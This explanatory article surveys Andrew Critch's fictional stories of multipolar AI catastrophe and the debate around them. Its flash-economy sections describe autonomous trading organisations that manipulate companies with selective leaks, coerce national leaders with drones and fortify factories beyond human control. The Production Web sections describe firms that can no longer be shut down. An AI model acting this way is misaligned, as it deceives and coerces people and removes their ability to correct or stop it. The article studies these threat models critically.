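# Andrew Critch's flash-war and flash-economy stories of AI catastrophe

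## The 2021 post and the idea behind its stories

Andrew Critch's flash-war and flash-economy stories are short fictional scenarios in which humanity dies out through artificial intelligence (AI), although no single person, company or machine causes the extinction. Critch published them on 31 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI risk, in the post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the flash wars, two countries' threats of instant retaliation turn a malfunction into a war that kills everyone. In the flash economy, automated trading organisations take over the world's production within about two years. The post also contains a slower story, the Production Web, where most of the reasoning behind the fast stories is easiest to see.

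Critch is a mathematician who worked as an algorithmic stock trader in New York before turning to AI safety research, most recently at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote the post for people who study existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that it ends humanity), and especially for AI researchers. Four months earlier, in another post, he had urged them to work on settings with many AI systems and many human stakeholders, but had given no concrete story of how such settings could lead to extinction. He gives several in the 2021 post. He deliberately offers almost no solutions because, although he thinks the problems are tractable, he also thinks a danger can be real before anyone knows how to stop it.

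All the stories are multipolar, meaning that many powerful actors or AI systems coexist. Critch leaves out unipolar scenarios, in which one actor or system dominates. He divides the stories by how fast AI goes from modest to transformative abilities, a transition called take-off. Part 1 of the post covers slow take-offs, which last years, and Part 2 covers fast ones, which last months or less. Critch is interested in a kind of process that can run at either speed, and he asks readers not to make too much of the division.

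### A walk to a restaurant

The idea behind Critch's stories is the robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because a distraction doesn't end it. If one person wanders off to look at something, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. The walk is agent-agnostic because people can trade places without changing where the group ends up. Whoever is in front tends to choose the path, and whoever is behind tends to follow.

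A process can have one of these properties without the other. A rumour is agent-agnostic because anyone can pass it on, but it isn't robust, since a single person who keeps quiet may end it. A hiking party that always waits for stragglers is robust against most disturbances, but it isn't agent-agnostic if only one guide knows the way. Critch worries about processes with both properties, because they continue even when a participant is removed or replaced.

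Critch expects a robust process to have a control loop, a mechanism that brings it back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. In an economy, competition can be that mechanism. A firm that slows its production loses business to firms that do not, and overall production speeds up again without anyone having to intend it. Critch wonders in passing whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust", and it probably would, since the process may be disrupted and then recover. He also declines to treat RAAPs as agents, which he thinks would confuse more than it explained.

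In the restaurant example, it may be easier to keep one person from going by talking the whole group out of the plan than by persuading that person to go against the group. Critch suspects that some routes to AI catastrophe are similar, in that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not avert the outcome, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it. He therefore places the problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, described it in terms of markets in a comment posted as tkgilbert. He wrote that an agent-agnostic explanation starts with roles such as producer and consumer, and with whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators, before turning to what any particular firm did.

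### The Production Web

In the first version of the story, which Critch labels 1a, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants". The software reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them, and can even settle conflicts between employees. Companies that are slow to automate start to fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and takes over even some chief executives' jobs.

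The more automated a company is, the faster it can negotiate and close deals. A small economy forms among mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, electricity and a site. This is the web of the title, and it can make everything it needs without input from outside companies. One member develops an "engineer assistant" that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of the web's companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

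Up to this point almost everyone gains, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies now find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, which removes the paper trail that auditors relied on. Regulators cannot work out how the companies produce so much. Courts can do little, because American antitrust cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers are better off. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

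Critch writes that each company's objective could be loosely described as maximising production in its sector, but it is actually a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices early in the software boom. People eventually become certain that these objectives are incompatible with their long-term survival. By then the companies' facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies no longer have to please humans, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

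In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander considered how an economy could keep growing after it stopped serving its customers. Critch credits him with the phrase "ascended economy", which means a closed circle of firms that do business with one another and need no people. Alexander imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells to the other, and the pair could expand forever even if no human wanted either product. He doubted that anything like this would arise on purpose. The first companies have to sell to humans, the next ones to companies that sell to humans, and so on, which should tie the whole chain to human demand. But accident or drift could break that tie. If each of a hundred layers is slightly out of line with the layer it serves, the hundredth may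 be very far from anything people want. Opaque objectives play much the same role in Critch's Production Web. They are close enough to what people want at the start, and nothing in the story corrects them later.

### Changing who does what

Critch then retells the story with jobs automated in a different order. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant. It automates engineers, sometimes up to the chief technology officer, before managers. Some companies use it to build negotiating software because they still have deals to make. The "manager assistant" comes later, as an outgrowth of the coding assistant.

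Version 1c goes back to management software and changes the institutions instead. Some banks automate themselves and keep the companies as clients. Regulators also resist more, demanding detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries loosen their rules too or decline in importance. Citizens ask for a shutdown, but governments can find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. All three versions end with the same sentence about land, water and oxygen.

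This is a sensible way to test a story, within limits. If the details of a scenario are interchangeable, it is much less vulnerable to the objection that every detail might turn out otherwise, making the whole chain very improbable. For example, it doesn't matter whether software replaces managers or engineers first if both orders lead to the same outcome.

However, the retellings all assume that competition punishes slowness in every sector, regulators always lag, and the companies' objectives make no lasting provision for human survival. Call these shared assumptions A. The chance of extinction by this route is P(A) × P(extinction given A). Swapping managers for engineers suggests that the ending does not depend on one incidental choice, which bears on the second factor but not on P(A). Because Critch wrote the variants himself, their agreement shows only that he can tell the story several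 ways. He did not run a simulation or fit a model to data.

A reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* on LessWrong questioned this shared background. The reviewer considered the post among the most important on AI catastrophe, but was unconvinced that a large part of the economy "always can and does make the most efficient change". Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt against automation. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most such factors. That may be right, but the likelihood of the ending depends on these factors, and versions 1a to 1c do not vary them.

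Extinction is only one of several possible outcomes in a later version of the Production Web story. Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell used the story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), their classification of large-scale risks from AI, to illustrate harm for which no one in particular is accountable. In this version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. Resources still run down at an alarming rate, but people must then decide whether and how to stop the web by force. At best they shut it down and endure decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine, and at worst they fight the companies or die before they can organise a defence. Every retelling keeps the loss of control, which Critch and Russell attribute to competition and to people's inability to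 agree on when to slow down. Competition rewards firms both for automating internally and for preferring automated trading partners.

### Two explanations and their remedies

If one of these stories came true, the catastrophe could be explained in two ways. An agent-focused explanation would be that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part and none being the main cause. An agent-agnostic explanation would be that competitive pressure to produce made humans lose control and then drove them to extinction. Critch considers the two explanations compatible, like a chemist's and a biologist's accounts of the human body.

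Someone focused on agents would try to ensure that every AI system and company has a strong enough preference against sidelining or killing people, while someone focused on the process would try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of dealing. Critch calls both kinds of work valuable and "arguably necessary", though he concedes that nobody has yet worked out what a tolerable level would be in any given industry. The 2023 paper is a little more concrete. It calls for regulatory foresight and coordination, and cites as a precedent the US Food and Drug Administration, which protects people from harms that no individual shopper could detect, such as traces of lead in food.

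Critch credits other writers' ideas for the process view. Besides the ascended economy, he cites "Meditations on Moloch", an earlier essay by Alexander on why a system can persist when everyone in it hates it, in which the god Moloch stands in for the missing culprit. Critch also credits the idea of structural risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting all AI dangers into accidents and misuse, because both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They gave the example of the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent but disputed reading of history, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause the First World War, although the trains ran as intended and no one misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many such situations changing one agent's behaviour would barely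 change the risk, and that, as with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

That is very near to a RAAP. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one idea from this line of work as essentially the same as Critch's. Critch thought the earlier discussion had paid too little attention to the control loops that keep a bad structure in place. He also criticised his own field, because social scientists and humanities scholars were finding most of these processes, and almost no researchers thought technically about both extinction from AI and group behaviour.

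The fast stories are partly a way of getting those technical researchers interested. Very rapid change is worth considering in its own right because it could catch humanity even more off guard than a slow decline. Critch also points out that machines make a larger share of the decisions in a fast story. This gives a computer scientist a better chance of completely specifying each machine's observations, objectives and next actions than in a slow story, which depends on boards, voters and regulators whose behavior nobody can write down in code. He suggests that for some researchers, the easiest way to prevent the slow disasters may be to study the fast ones first, then hand some of the steps back to slower humans and see what changes.

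## The flash war: how two deterrents become one catastrophe

The flash war in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* begins with two countries trying to prevent an attack. Country A develops AI that monitors foreign arsenals, which might be nuclear missiles or fleets of lethal autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without a human operator). Country B does the same. Each country hopes its rival won't attack, knowing that the other would notice and retaliate.

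In version 1a, both countries set up their detection systems to respond automatically to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies. Country A's system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In version 1b, teams of people monitor the systems' reports, and their governments have publicly ordered them to retaliate on the same scale if they see an attack. Country A's system also malfunctions in this version and gives one of the teams false information, which leads to a war that kills everyone.

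The orders are public because a secret threat deters no one. They also leave the teams no choice, since a rival who expects hesitation might risk an attack. But orders that guarantee retaliation after a real attack also guarantee it after a false alarm. Suppose Country A's system reports missiles that do not exist, and Country A launches. Country B's system then detects a real attack, and it retaliates as promised. A failure in one of the two systems is enough to start a war, even if nobody wants one.

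Critch says the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, "the deterrence of major threats with major threats". The stand-off is robust because a country that drops its threat while its rival keeps one is exposed, so it has a strong reason to bring the threat back. The war also requires a malfunction, since nothing pushes the two countries towards it in the way that competition pushes companies towards automation in the Production Web. Critch doesn't explain how a war between two alliances would kill people in countries that belong to neither.

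Critch accepts that someone could classify the flash wars as accidents, and that more reliable detection systems would make them less likely. But a malfunction is this dangerous only because each country answers threats with threats. He suggests that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call this a structural risk, since it comes from the relationship between the countries, which distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate. Engineers can reduce the accident risk by making false alarms rarer, and diplomats can try to reduce the structural risk by making a false alarm less deadly.

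Critch thinks a flash war might be more likely to end in extinction than a slower war, because a slower war would give outsiders more chances to propose peace. But he thinks a slow war could also end in extinction. In his example, each side in a world war reluctantly keeps building autonomous robots that target the other side's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left.

### How much a human in the loop changes

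An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether anyone can stop the retaliation. Suppose that each country's system produces, on average, one false alarm per century that is serious enough to trigger retaliation. Let r be that rate per year, T the number of years, and h the share of these alarms that people stop. If alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, then

P(war) = 1 − e^(−2rT(1 − h)).

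With r = 0.01, T = 50 and nobody to intervene, the two systems produce one such alarm on average, and the chance of war is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. If people stop nine alarms in ten, the average number that get through falls to 0.1 and the chance of war to about 10%. Detection systems with a tenth as many false alarms would have the same effect. To get the risk down to 1%, people would have to stop 99 alarms in 100.

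So the same process can become far less dangerous when someone else carries it out. Critch is right that putting people in the loop does not remove the threat of war. But his two versions end the same way only because he has the people in 1b obey. If they always obey, h is zero and including them does not reduce the danger.

Real officers have disobeyed protocol. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov saw a Soviet early-warning system report five American missile launches. As Rodriguez recounts in her introduction to a podcast interview about military AI, protocol required Petrov to report the attack to his superiors. He didn't, because he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he was right that the alarm was false. Rodriguez thinks a report would almost certainly have led to retaliation, but this is hard to know, since his superiors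 might also have doubted the alarm. The teams in 1b have less discretion than Petrov did, because they have been ordered to launch.

There were other false alarms. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and showed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced more false warnings. Both times, officers checked the warnings against other sensors and found no missiles.

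This record is reassuring about the people and checks between an alarm and a launch, but it is too short to give a good estimate of their reliability. If people stopped only nine in ten dangerous alarms, they would still get through four alarms without a war about two-thirds of the time. The formula's steady rate also understates the danger in a real crisis, when officers already expect an attack and are more likely to believe a false alarm.

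### Would leaders delegate this much?

In the comments on Critch's post, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, doubted that competition would end in catastrophe unless AI systems badly failed their own users. He allowed that war could be an exception, since the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even if both had faithful AI advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

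Jesse Clifton, who works on conflict and bargaining between AI systems, replied with a flash war that seemed to need neither knowing recklessness nor badly misaligned AI. The reply appears in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, and the story has four steps:

1. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are extremely competent at making them.
2. The systems are mostly intent-aligned, meaning that they largely try to do what their own side's leaders want. They make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, tell the leaders about them, and persuade the leaders in good faith that this is the best strategy and will not end in catastrophe.
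3. Something triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best bet is to keep relying on the systems.
4. The systems fight on until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed for good, because they are poor at bargaining and neither side can tell how determined the other is.

Shulman found it hardest to believe that leaders would hand over control completely and irreversibly to incompetent systems. He would expect an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without direction from human leaders to "not be awful at forecasting that risk". He accepted that a failure to bargain could destroy both sides, but thought this outcome should not be surprising on average, because the AI should have given its leaders a well-calibrated forecast.

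Clifton was less sure that leaders would avoid systems that forecast badly. They might see AI outperform people in many other fields and wrongly infer that it also forecasts better. Competition could rush them into using it before anyone had tested it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge the systems correctly, the reason might be successful research on cooperation between AI systems, such as realistic simulations of conflict and tools for inspecting how one system reasons about another. Clifton also separated two meanings of "irreversible". Leaders might be unable to take back control, or they might be able to but choose not to, because events were moving so quickly that stepping in could put their side at a decisive disadvantage.

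Shulman's objection is strong against the story as Clifton told it, where the advisers wrongly reassure their leaders. It is weaker against flash wars in general, because an accurate forecast does not prevent a war. An adviser might correctly tell a president that a hair-trigger policy carries a 1% risk of war each year, and the president might accept that risk for the sake of deterrence. Over fifty years, the risk would add up to about 40%. Shulman had already allowed for cases like this, where leaders knowingly take an enormous risk.

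A more recent article, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, gives practical reasons to expect that states will keep nuclear decisions away from AI. An AI system would have to be more capable than people and extremely hard to fool, since an enemy would try to manipulate the data it received, and there is very little data to train it on. This supports Shulman's view of what sensible leaders would do. But the shortage of data also makes Clifton's first step easier to imagine, because leaders would have few real crises in which to discover that a generally impressive system handled crises badly.

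In September 2021 Sammy Martin proposed a related scenario called "Automated War". Countries put AI systems in charge of drone armies, automatic factories and surveillance. The systems pursue their operators' goals well, but they are bad at modelling one another and at predicting whether they would win a fight over valuable resources. These flaws lead to arms races and then to wars that the systems have committed in advance to fight. The flaws are hard to find in testing because they appear only when the systems face each other with little human feedback. Martin recognised that the story also needs some failure of intent alignment, because otherwise the operators could tell the systems to stand down once the war began to harm their own side. Clifton's story avoids this problem because its leaders could stop the war but are afraid to.

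### From flash crash to flash war

Military analysts used the term "flash war" before Critch did. Paul Scharre, who headed the Pentagon group behind the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, has done much to popularise it. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) examined how weapons that choose their own targets could cause catastrophic accidents. His book *Army of None* (2018) opens with Petrov's false alarm and has a part called "Flash War". In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), published in Foreign Policy, he compared the danger to flash crashes, in which trading algorithms send markets tumbling within minutes.

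The best-known flash crash happened on 6 May 2010. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%, but it regained most of the loss before trading closed. Part of the recovery began after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in a major stock-index futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which halt trading when a price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, has suggested that armed forces adopt a similar safeguard for their AI systems.

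An exchange can use a circuit breaker to stop every trader at the same moment, so no one loses by stopping first. It can also cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. Two countries at war have no equivalent authority above them, so it is unclear who would operate a circuit breaker. Each country would have to trust that the other had really paused, and neither could undo a strike. They could agree in advance on a pause and a way to verify it, but the distrust that makes a pause necessary also makes it difficult to negotiate.

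Scharre was still making the comparison in October 2025, when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded an interview with him. He worried about interactions so fast that people would struggle to control the escalation. This worry applies less to nuclear missiles, which take roughly half an hour to fly between continents however fast the computers are. It applies more to cyberattacks or short-range drone fighting, where slow human decisions are the main delay. A flash war of that kind could still lead to a nuclear one if, for example, a cyberattack spread into a nuclear command system and looked like preparation for a first strike.

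Escalation can also be very quick when people approve every step. In a fictional crisis published by the US National Defense University (NDU Press, 2018), an American AI system called EARS warns that China may be about to seize islands in the South China Sea. It recommends a stronger military posture as a deterrent, and American leaders order a show of force at 5:15 am. A Chinese system called AMAS interprets this as preparation for an attack and recommends a limited strike on American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases. Chinese leaders authorise it at 5:20. Unlike Critch's versions, the story doesn't depend on a malfunction. Each system makes a plausible guess about the other side, and the leaders have about five minutes to question it.

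### Language models in attack-or-wait games

Researchers have begun to put language models in simulated conflicts. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a model play a simple game. In every round each player chose either to attack or to do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. A player did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. The players could not see each other's reasoning, and in the basic game they did not know how many rounds there would be.

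Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Each model played 20 games in each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

Adding a third player raised the share of games with a war by 16.3 percentage points. Some rise is expected, since there is one more player who might attack. Sonnet started no wars in the basic game, so the other three models fought all 52 wars there, in 60 games. If the third player had behaved like the first two, those models would have fought about 57 wars in 60 three-player games, close to the 59 they did fight. But Sonnet went from no wars in 20 games to six. An extra player with the same habits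 cannot explain that, so the larger group seems to have changed how Sonnet played.

The messages helped even though they were not binding. In one game GPT-5 proposed that each player announce any attack one round in advance, which would have ruled out surprise attacks. In another, a GPT-5 player answered an offer of cooperation by declaring that it was attacking immediately.

We can learn little from these games about how a real command system would handle a false alarm, because they contain no false alarms, no partial retaliation and no way to check whether an attack is real. In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, so the models were mostly reacting to the payoffs they had just read rather than escalating step by step. Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave in the same way. The differences between models matter more for anyone considering one as a military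 adviser. Across all four conditions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's, so a government that replaced one model with another might unintentionally change the military advice it receives.

Other simulations have given models a larger role. Chupilkin notes that language models in earlier war games often showed a strong tendency to escalate and differed greatly from one another. Researchers at King's College London tested models in simulated nuclear crises. An AI Frontiers article objects that such studies let a language model decide on a full nuclear strike, which no state is likely to allow. The article still considers it possible that AI is already making people more likely to choose war, and simulations of AI advising human leaders would test that better.

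### Promises to keep humans in control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of the actions critical to any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision.

Neither promise covers autonomous weapons, which could make up the arsenals in Critch's story. Governments have discussed such weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons without agreeing on a treaty, and they are divided over whether new rules should be legally binding.

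A promise of human control, if kept, would rule out version 1a for the weapons it covers. It would not rule out 1b, where people are involved in the decision but follow orders their government gave long before the alarm, or the fictional crisis with five minutes between decisions. To prevent those wars, governments would also have to give the people involved enough time to check a warning and permission to disbelieve it.

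## The flash economy: how automated traders take over production

The flash economy is the fast version of the Production Web, which Critch labels 1d in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Nothing in it malfunctions, so no alarm goes off, and almost everyone gains for the first year. The traders are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are organisations run by software. The software makes deals and carries them out through "smart contracts", agreements enforced by computer code. DAOs existed before Critch wrote, but people usually steered them by voting on proposals, whereas the DAOs in his story find business and negotiate on their own.

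### The first six months

On Day 1 a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin. More trade in GasCoin would raise its value, so CoinMart also gives away software that can negotiate in ordinary language. Developers use it to build DAOs that search the web for profitable partnerships between businesses, email the people involved and take a cut of the profits in GasCoin. Five DAOs are running by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60. At this stage they only broker deals, and regulators have no obvious reason to shut them down.

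Most DAOs discover within a week that better bargaining would earn them more GasCoin, so they make deals with human companies for computing power to experiment with. By Day 90, many can very reliably predict the behavior of human institutions, including the stock market, and can work out private information. Many also run their own AI research. One DAO sets up anonymous news sites, and between Days 90 and 100 such sites start leaking information about companies. The DAO chooses true leaks that shift a company's position just enough to make it more willing to deal. Readers don't know who runs the sites, and a company would struggle to win a libel case over a true story.

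By Day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. The companies profit, and their customers get free goods and services. Only well-connected executives and governments with good surveillance notice how much of the economy DAOs now broker, and they don't organise in time. Several DAOs have also paid mining and construction companies to start building large, well-defended facilities, and robotics companies to build machines that can operate them. All this work begins within six months, and it gives the DAOs their own production rather than just a share of other people's.

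### Free houses, then factories

In months 6 to 12, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys control of many major real estate companies. It builds free solar-powered homes and farms run by robots. Other DAOs subsidise the project because it improves their reputation too. Carpenters who lose their jobs to robots get generous severance. Homeowners, who might resent falling house prices and call for regulation, get free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses. DAOs also choose much of the news people read, and some religious leaders call the new economy a miracle. A few officials worry, but governments are slower to act together than they would be in a pandemic, because the DAOs seem to be doing good.

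At the start of year two, a news site announces that a DAO has persuaded every nuclear-armed country to give up its nuclear weapons. Lethal drones have been sent to pressure some of the leaders. The public celebrates, and humanity loses the strongest weapons it could have used against the DAOs' facilities.

The DAOs openly threaten people here for the first time in the story, and this is probably its least convincing step. Until then, people have accepted offers that benefited them. A president who finds an armed drone at the door has a reason to raise the alarm and armed forces to call on. The DAOs would have to frighten several such leaders at about the same time without any of them going public.

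Three DAOs, including the one that builds houses, then start covering the Earth with factories that mine materials and build more factories. A DAO that expands faster has more to trade and a stronger position in any future war. When one pulls ahead, the three avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three conical sectors, and each DAO fortifies its own. As in the slower versions of the story, people recognise the danger too late and die out as resources run down.

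### Checking the numbers

The housing figures are sound. Ten carpenters with robots build a house in six hours, so 100,000 carpenters in crews of ten finish 10,000 houses a day if each crew completes one. Robots raise the rate to 100,000 a day by the end of month 12. Critch says this is fast enough to house around a billion people within their children's lifetimes, which is cautious, since it would take just under seven years at four people to a house. Finding enough land with water and drains where people want to live might take longer than building the houses.

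The factory figures fit together less well. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more each day. Six hours apiece allows only four a day, unless a factory sometimes works on two at once. That is a small slip, but the growth rate matters more. If one factory becomes six in a day, the number after t days is

N(t) = 6^t.

The Earth has about 15 billion hectares of land. Critch gives no size for a factory, but if each one covered a hectare, the factories would fill all of this land in 13 days. If each factory exhausted its resources and shut down after a day, filling the land would take about 15 days.

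In Critch's story, these events last for months, so something must slow the factories down. A limited supply of materials might do so. If each factory contained 1,000 tonnes of steel, covering the land would take 15 trillion tonnes, nearly 8,000 times what the world's steelmakers now produce in a year. Distance might also slow them. If each factory could build only on the next hectare, and took six hours to do so, the built-up area would spread outwards by 400 metres a day and take more than a century to reach the far side of the planet. To finish in six months, the DAOs would have to ship starter factories to roughly 10,000 places.

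Mining, power and shipping would therefore limit how fast construction could go, and people could disrupt all three while they still ran part of them. The bargaining in the story could plausibly happen at the speed of software, but the construction is much harder to fit into two years.

### Would competition produce such factories?

Critch takes no position on exactly how fast the events in the story could happen. He suggests that self-copying factories may be more likely in a world of many competing powers than under a single ruler. A single ruler could build them too, but competition selects for companies and DAOs that produce things faster.

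A simple growth model shows where this argument works. Let fast-expanding DAOs grow at a rate f and cautious ones at a lower rate c. If R(0) is the ratio of fast to cautious DAOs at the start, then after a time t it is

R(t) = R(0) × e^((f − c)t).

Suppose one DAO in a hundred is fast, and the difference in growth rates is 0.1 a week. The fast ones would take 46 weeks to become half the total, so their advantage would barely show in the first six months. Self-copying factories would give a far larger advantage, and selection would then take only days. Competition explains well why such factories would spread once somebody had one, but it explains less well why anyone would design the first, since a single ruler who wanted more resources might also do that.

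Growth this fast could also end the competition between DAOs. At sixfold growth a day, a DAO that starts one day before its rivals has six times as many factories as they do. It might well prefer to take everything, which would leave the world with a single ruler after all.

Rivals may also learn not to undercut each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cite the German petrol market, where many stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one seller. The algorithms seem to have learned to keep prices high, which can happen without anyone intending it. This makes the DAOs' agreement to share out the Earth more plausible. But it counts against the idea that competition always rewards the fastest producer, since sellers who keep prices high usually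 sell less.

The kind of agent matters as well. Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which AI agents played a repeated game of cooperation and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups based on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, while those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Google's Gemini were often below 60%. Because the same selection process gave different results with different agents, the experiment counts somewhat against a theory of agent-agnostic processes, though one small game with older models is weak evidence.

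A newer test market, *Diagon* (2026), is closer to Critch's argument. Its agents cannot carry out their own tasks, so they post them and submit sealed bids to do one another's. At regular intervals, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. Researchers can measure whether a few agents end up with most of the money and work, and whether the agents reason more about fairness or about exploitation. The market can test whether selection favours ruthless bargainers, but not whether it leads to physical expansion, because the market has no land or factories.

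### A sudden takeover by many systems

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover by the speed of AI progress, the number of systems that take over and the systems' goals. They described the flash economy as a many-system version of a classic story in which one AI suddenly becomes superintelligent and seizes control. The jump in ability is still unprecedentedly fast, but it takes months, long enough for several systems to make it.

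The story requires someone to leak or share the breakthrough quickly, because otherwise one group could use it to dominate everyone else. In Critch's story, CoinMart gives its software away on Day 1. He is less clear about what happens later, when DAOs make their own discoveries and have strong reasons to keep them secret.

Slow stories have to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often after warnings and small disasters. In the flash economy, people have to misjudge the DAOs for only about a year, while the DAOs are giving them many gifts. Clarke and Martin thought the DAOs might be fairly easy to correct, but people would have no time to agree on the corrections and apply them. The story replaces the doubtful assumption that people are negligent for years with another doubtful assumption, that technology advances very suddenly.

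The story also depends on businesses moving quickly. The LessWrong reviewer's doubt that firms always make the most efficient change applied to nearly all of Critch's scenarios, but it is strongest here. The story requires almost every major company to sign a deal with a DAO within 150 days of the first DAO appearing, and many large firms take longer than that to approve an ordinary supplier. Some customers would also refuse a free house from an owner they could not identify.

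Critch's story contains a partial answer, since the DAOs only need companies to accept profitable offers, not to reorganise themselves. A few mines, manufacturers and computing suppliers might be enough to start building. Slow firms would delay the takeover, perhaps by years, but not necessarily prevent it. A delay would matter a great deal, because it would turn the flash economy into one of the slow stories and give people time to correct the DAOs.

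A commenter on Clarke and Martin's comparison saw no sharp line between the flash economy and a benign future close to Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services. Companies succeed by selling what others will pay for, the commenter argued, so AI systems in an economy would learn that cooperation benefits them. People had once had similar fears about IBM, Standard Oil and the railroad trusts, and competition and innovation had usually reduced such companies' power. One of the pair replied that the flash economy could turn out well if people could keep correcting the systems by denying them rewards when they misbehaved. They added that AI systems that seek power would be a specific reason to expect a worse outcome than from any past monopoly.

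The first year of Critch's story is nearly the same as the commenter's, with the DAOs prospering by giving people things they want. The two futures differ once the DAOs can get materials, energy and protection from one another, because human customers can then no longer discipline them by refusing to buy.

### AI agents in business since 2025

Critch's bargaining software was fiction in 2021, but AI agents have since made real deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents acting for the employees then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without asking them for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to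 the one its buyer already owned, and the employees exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

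These results support an early step in Critch's story. Better bargaining software earned more, and the people who lost out generally didn't notice. But the participants were colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive.

Running a business has proved harder. In the first phase of another experiment, reported by Anthropic in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money running an office shop that consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in San Francisco, New York and London, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80%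 but tripled the number of refunds.

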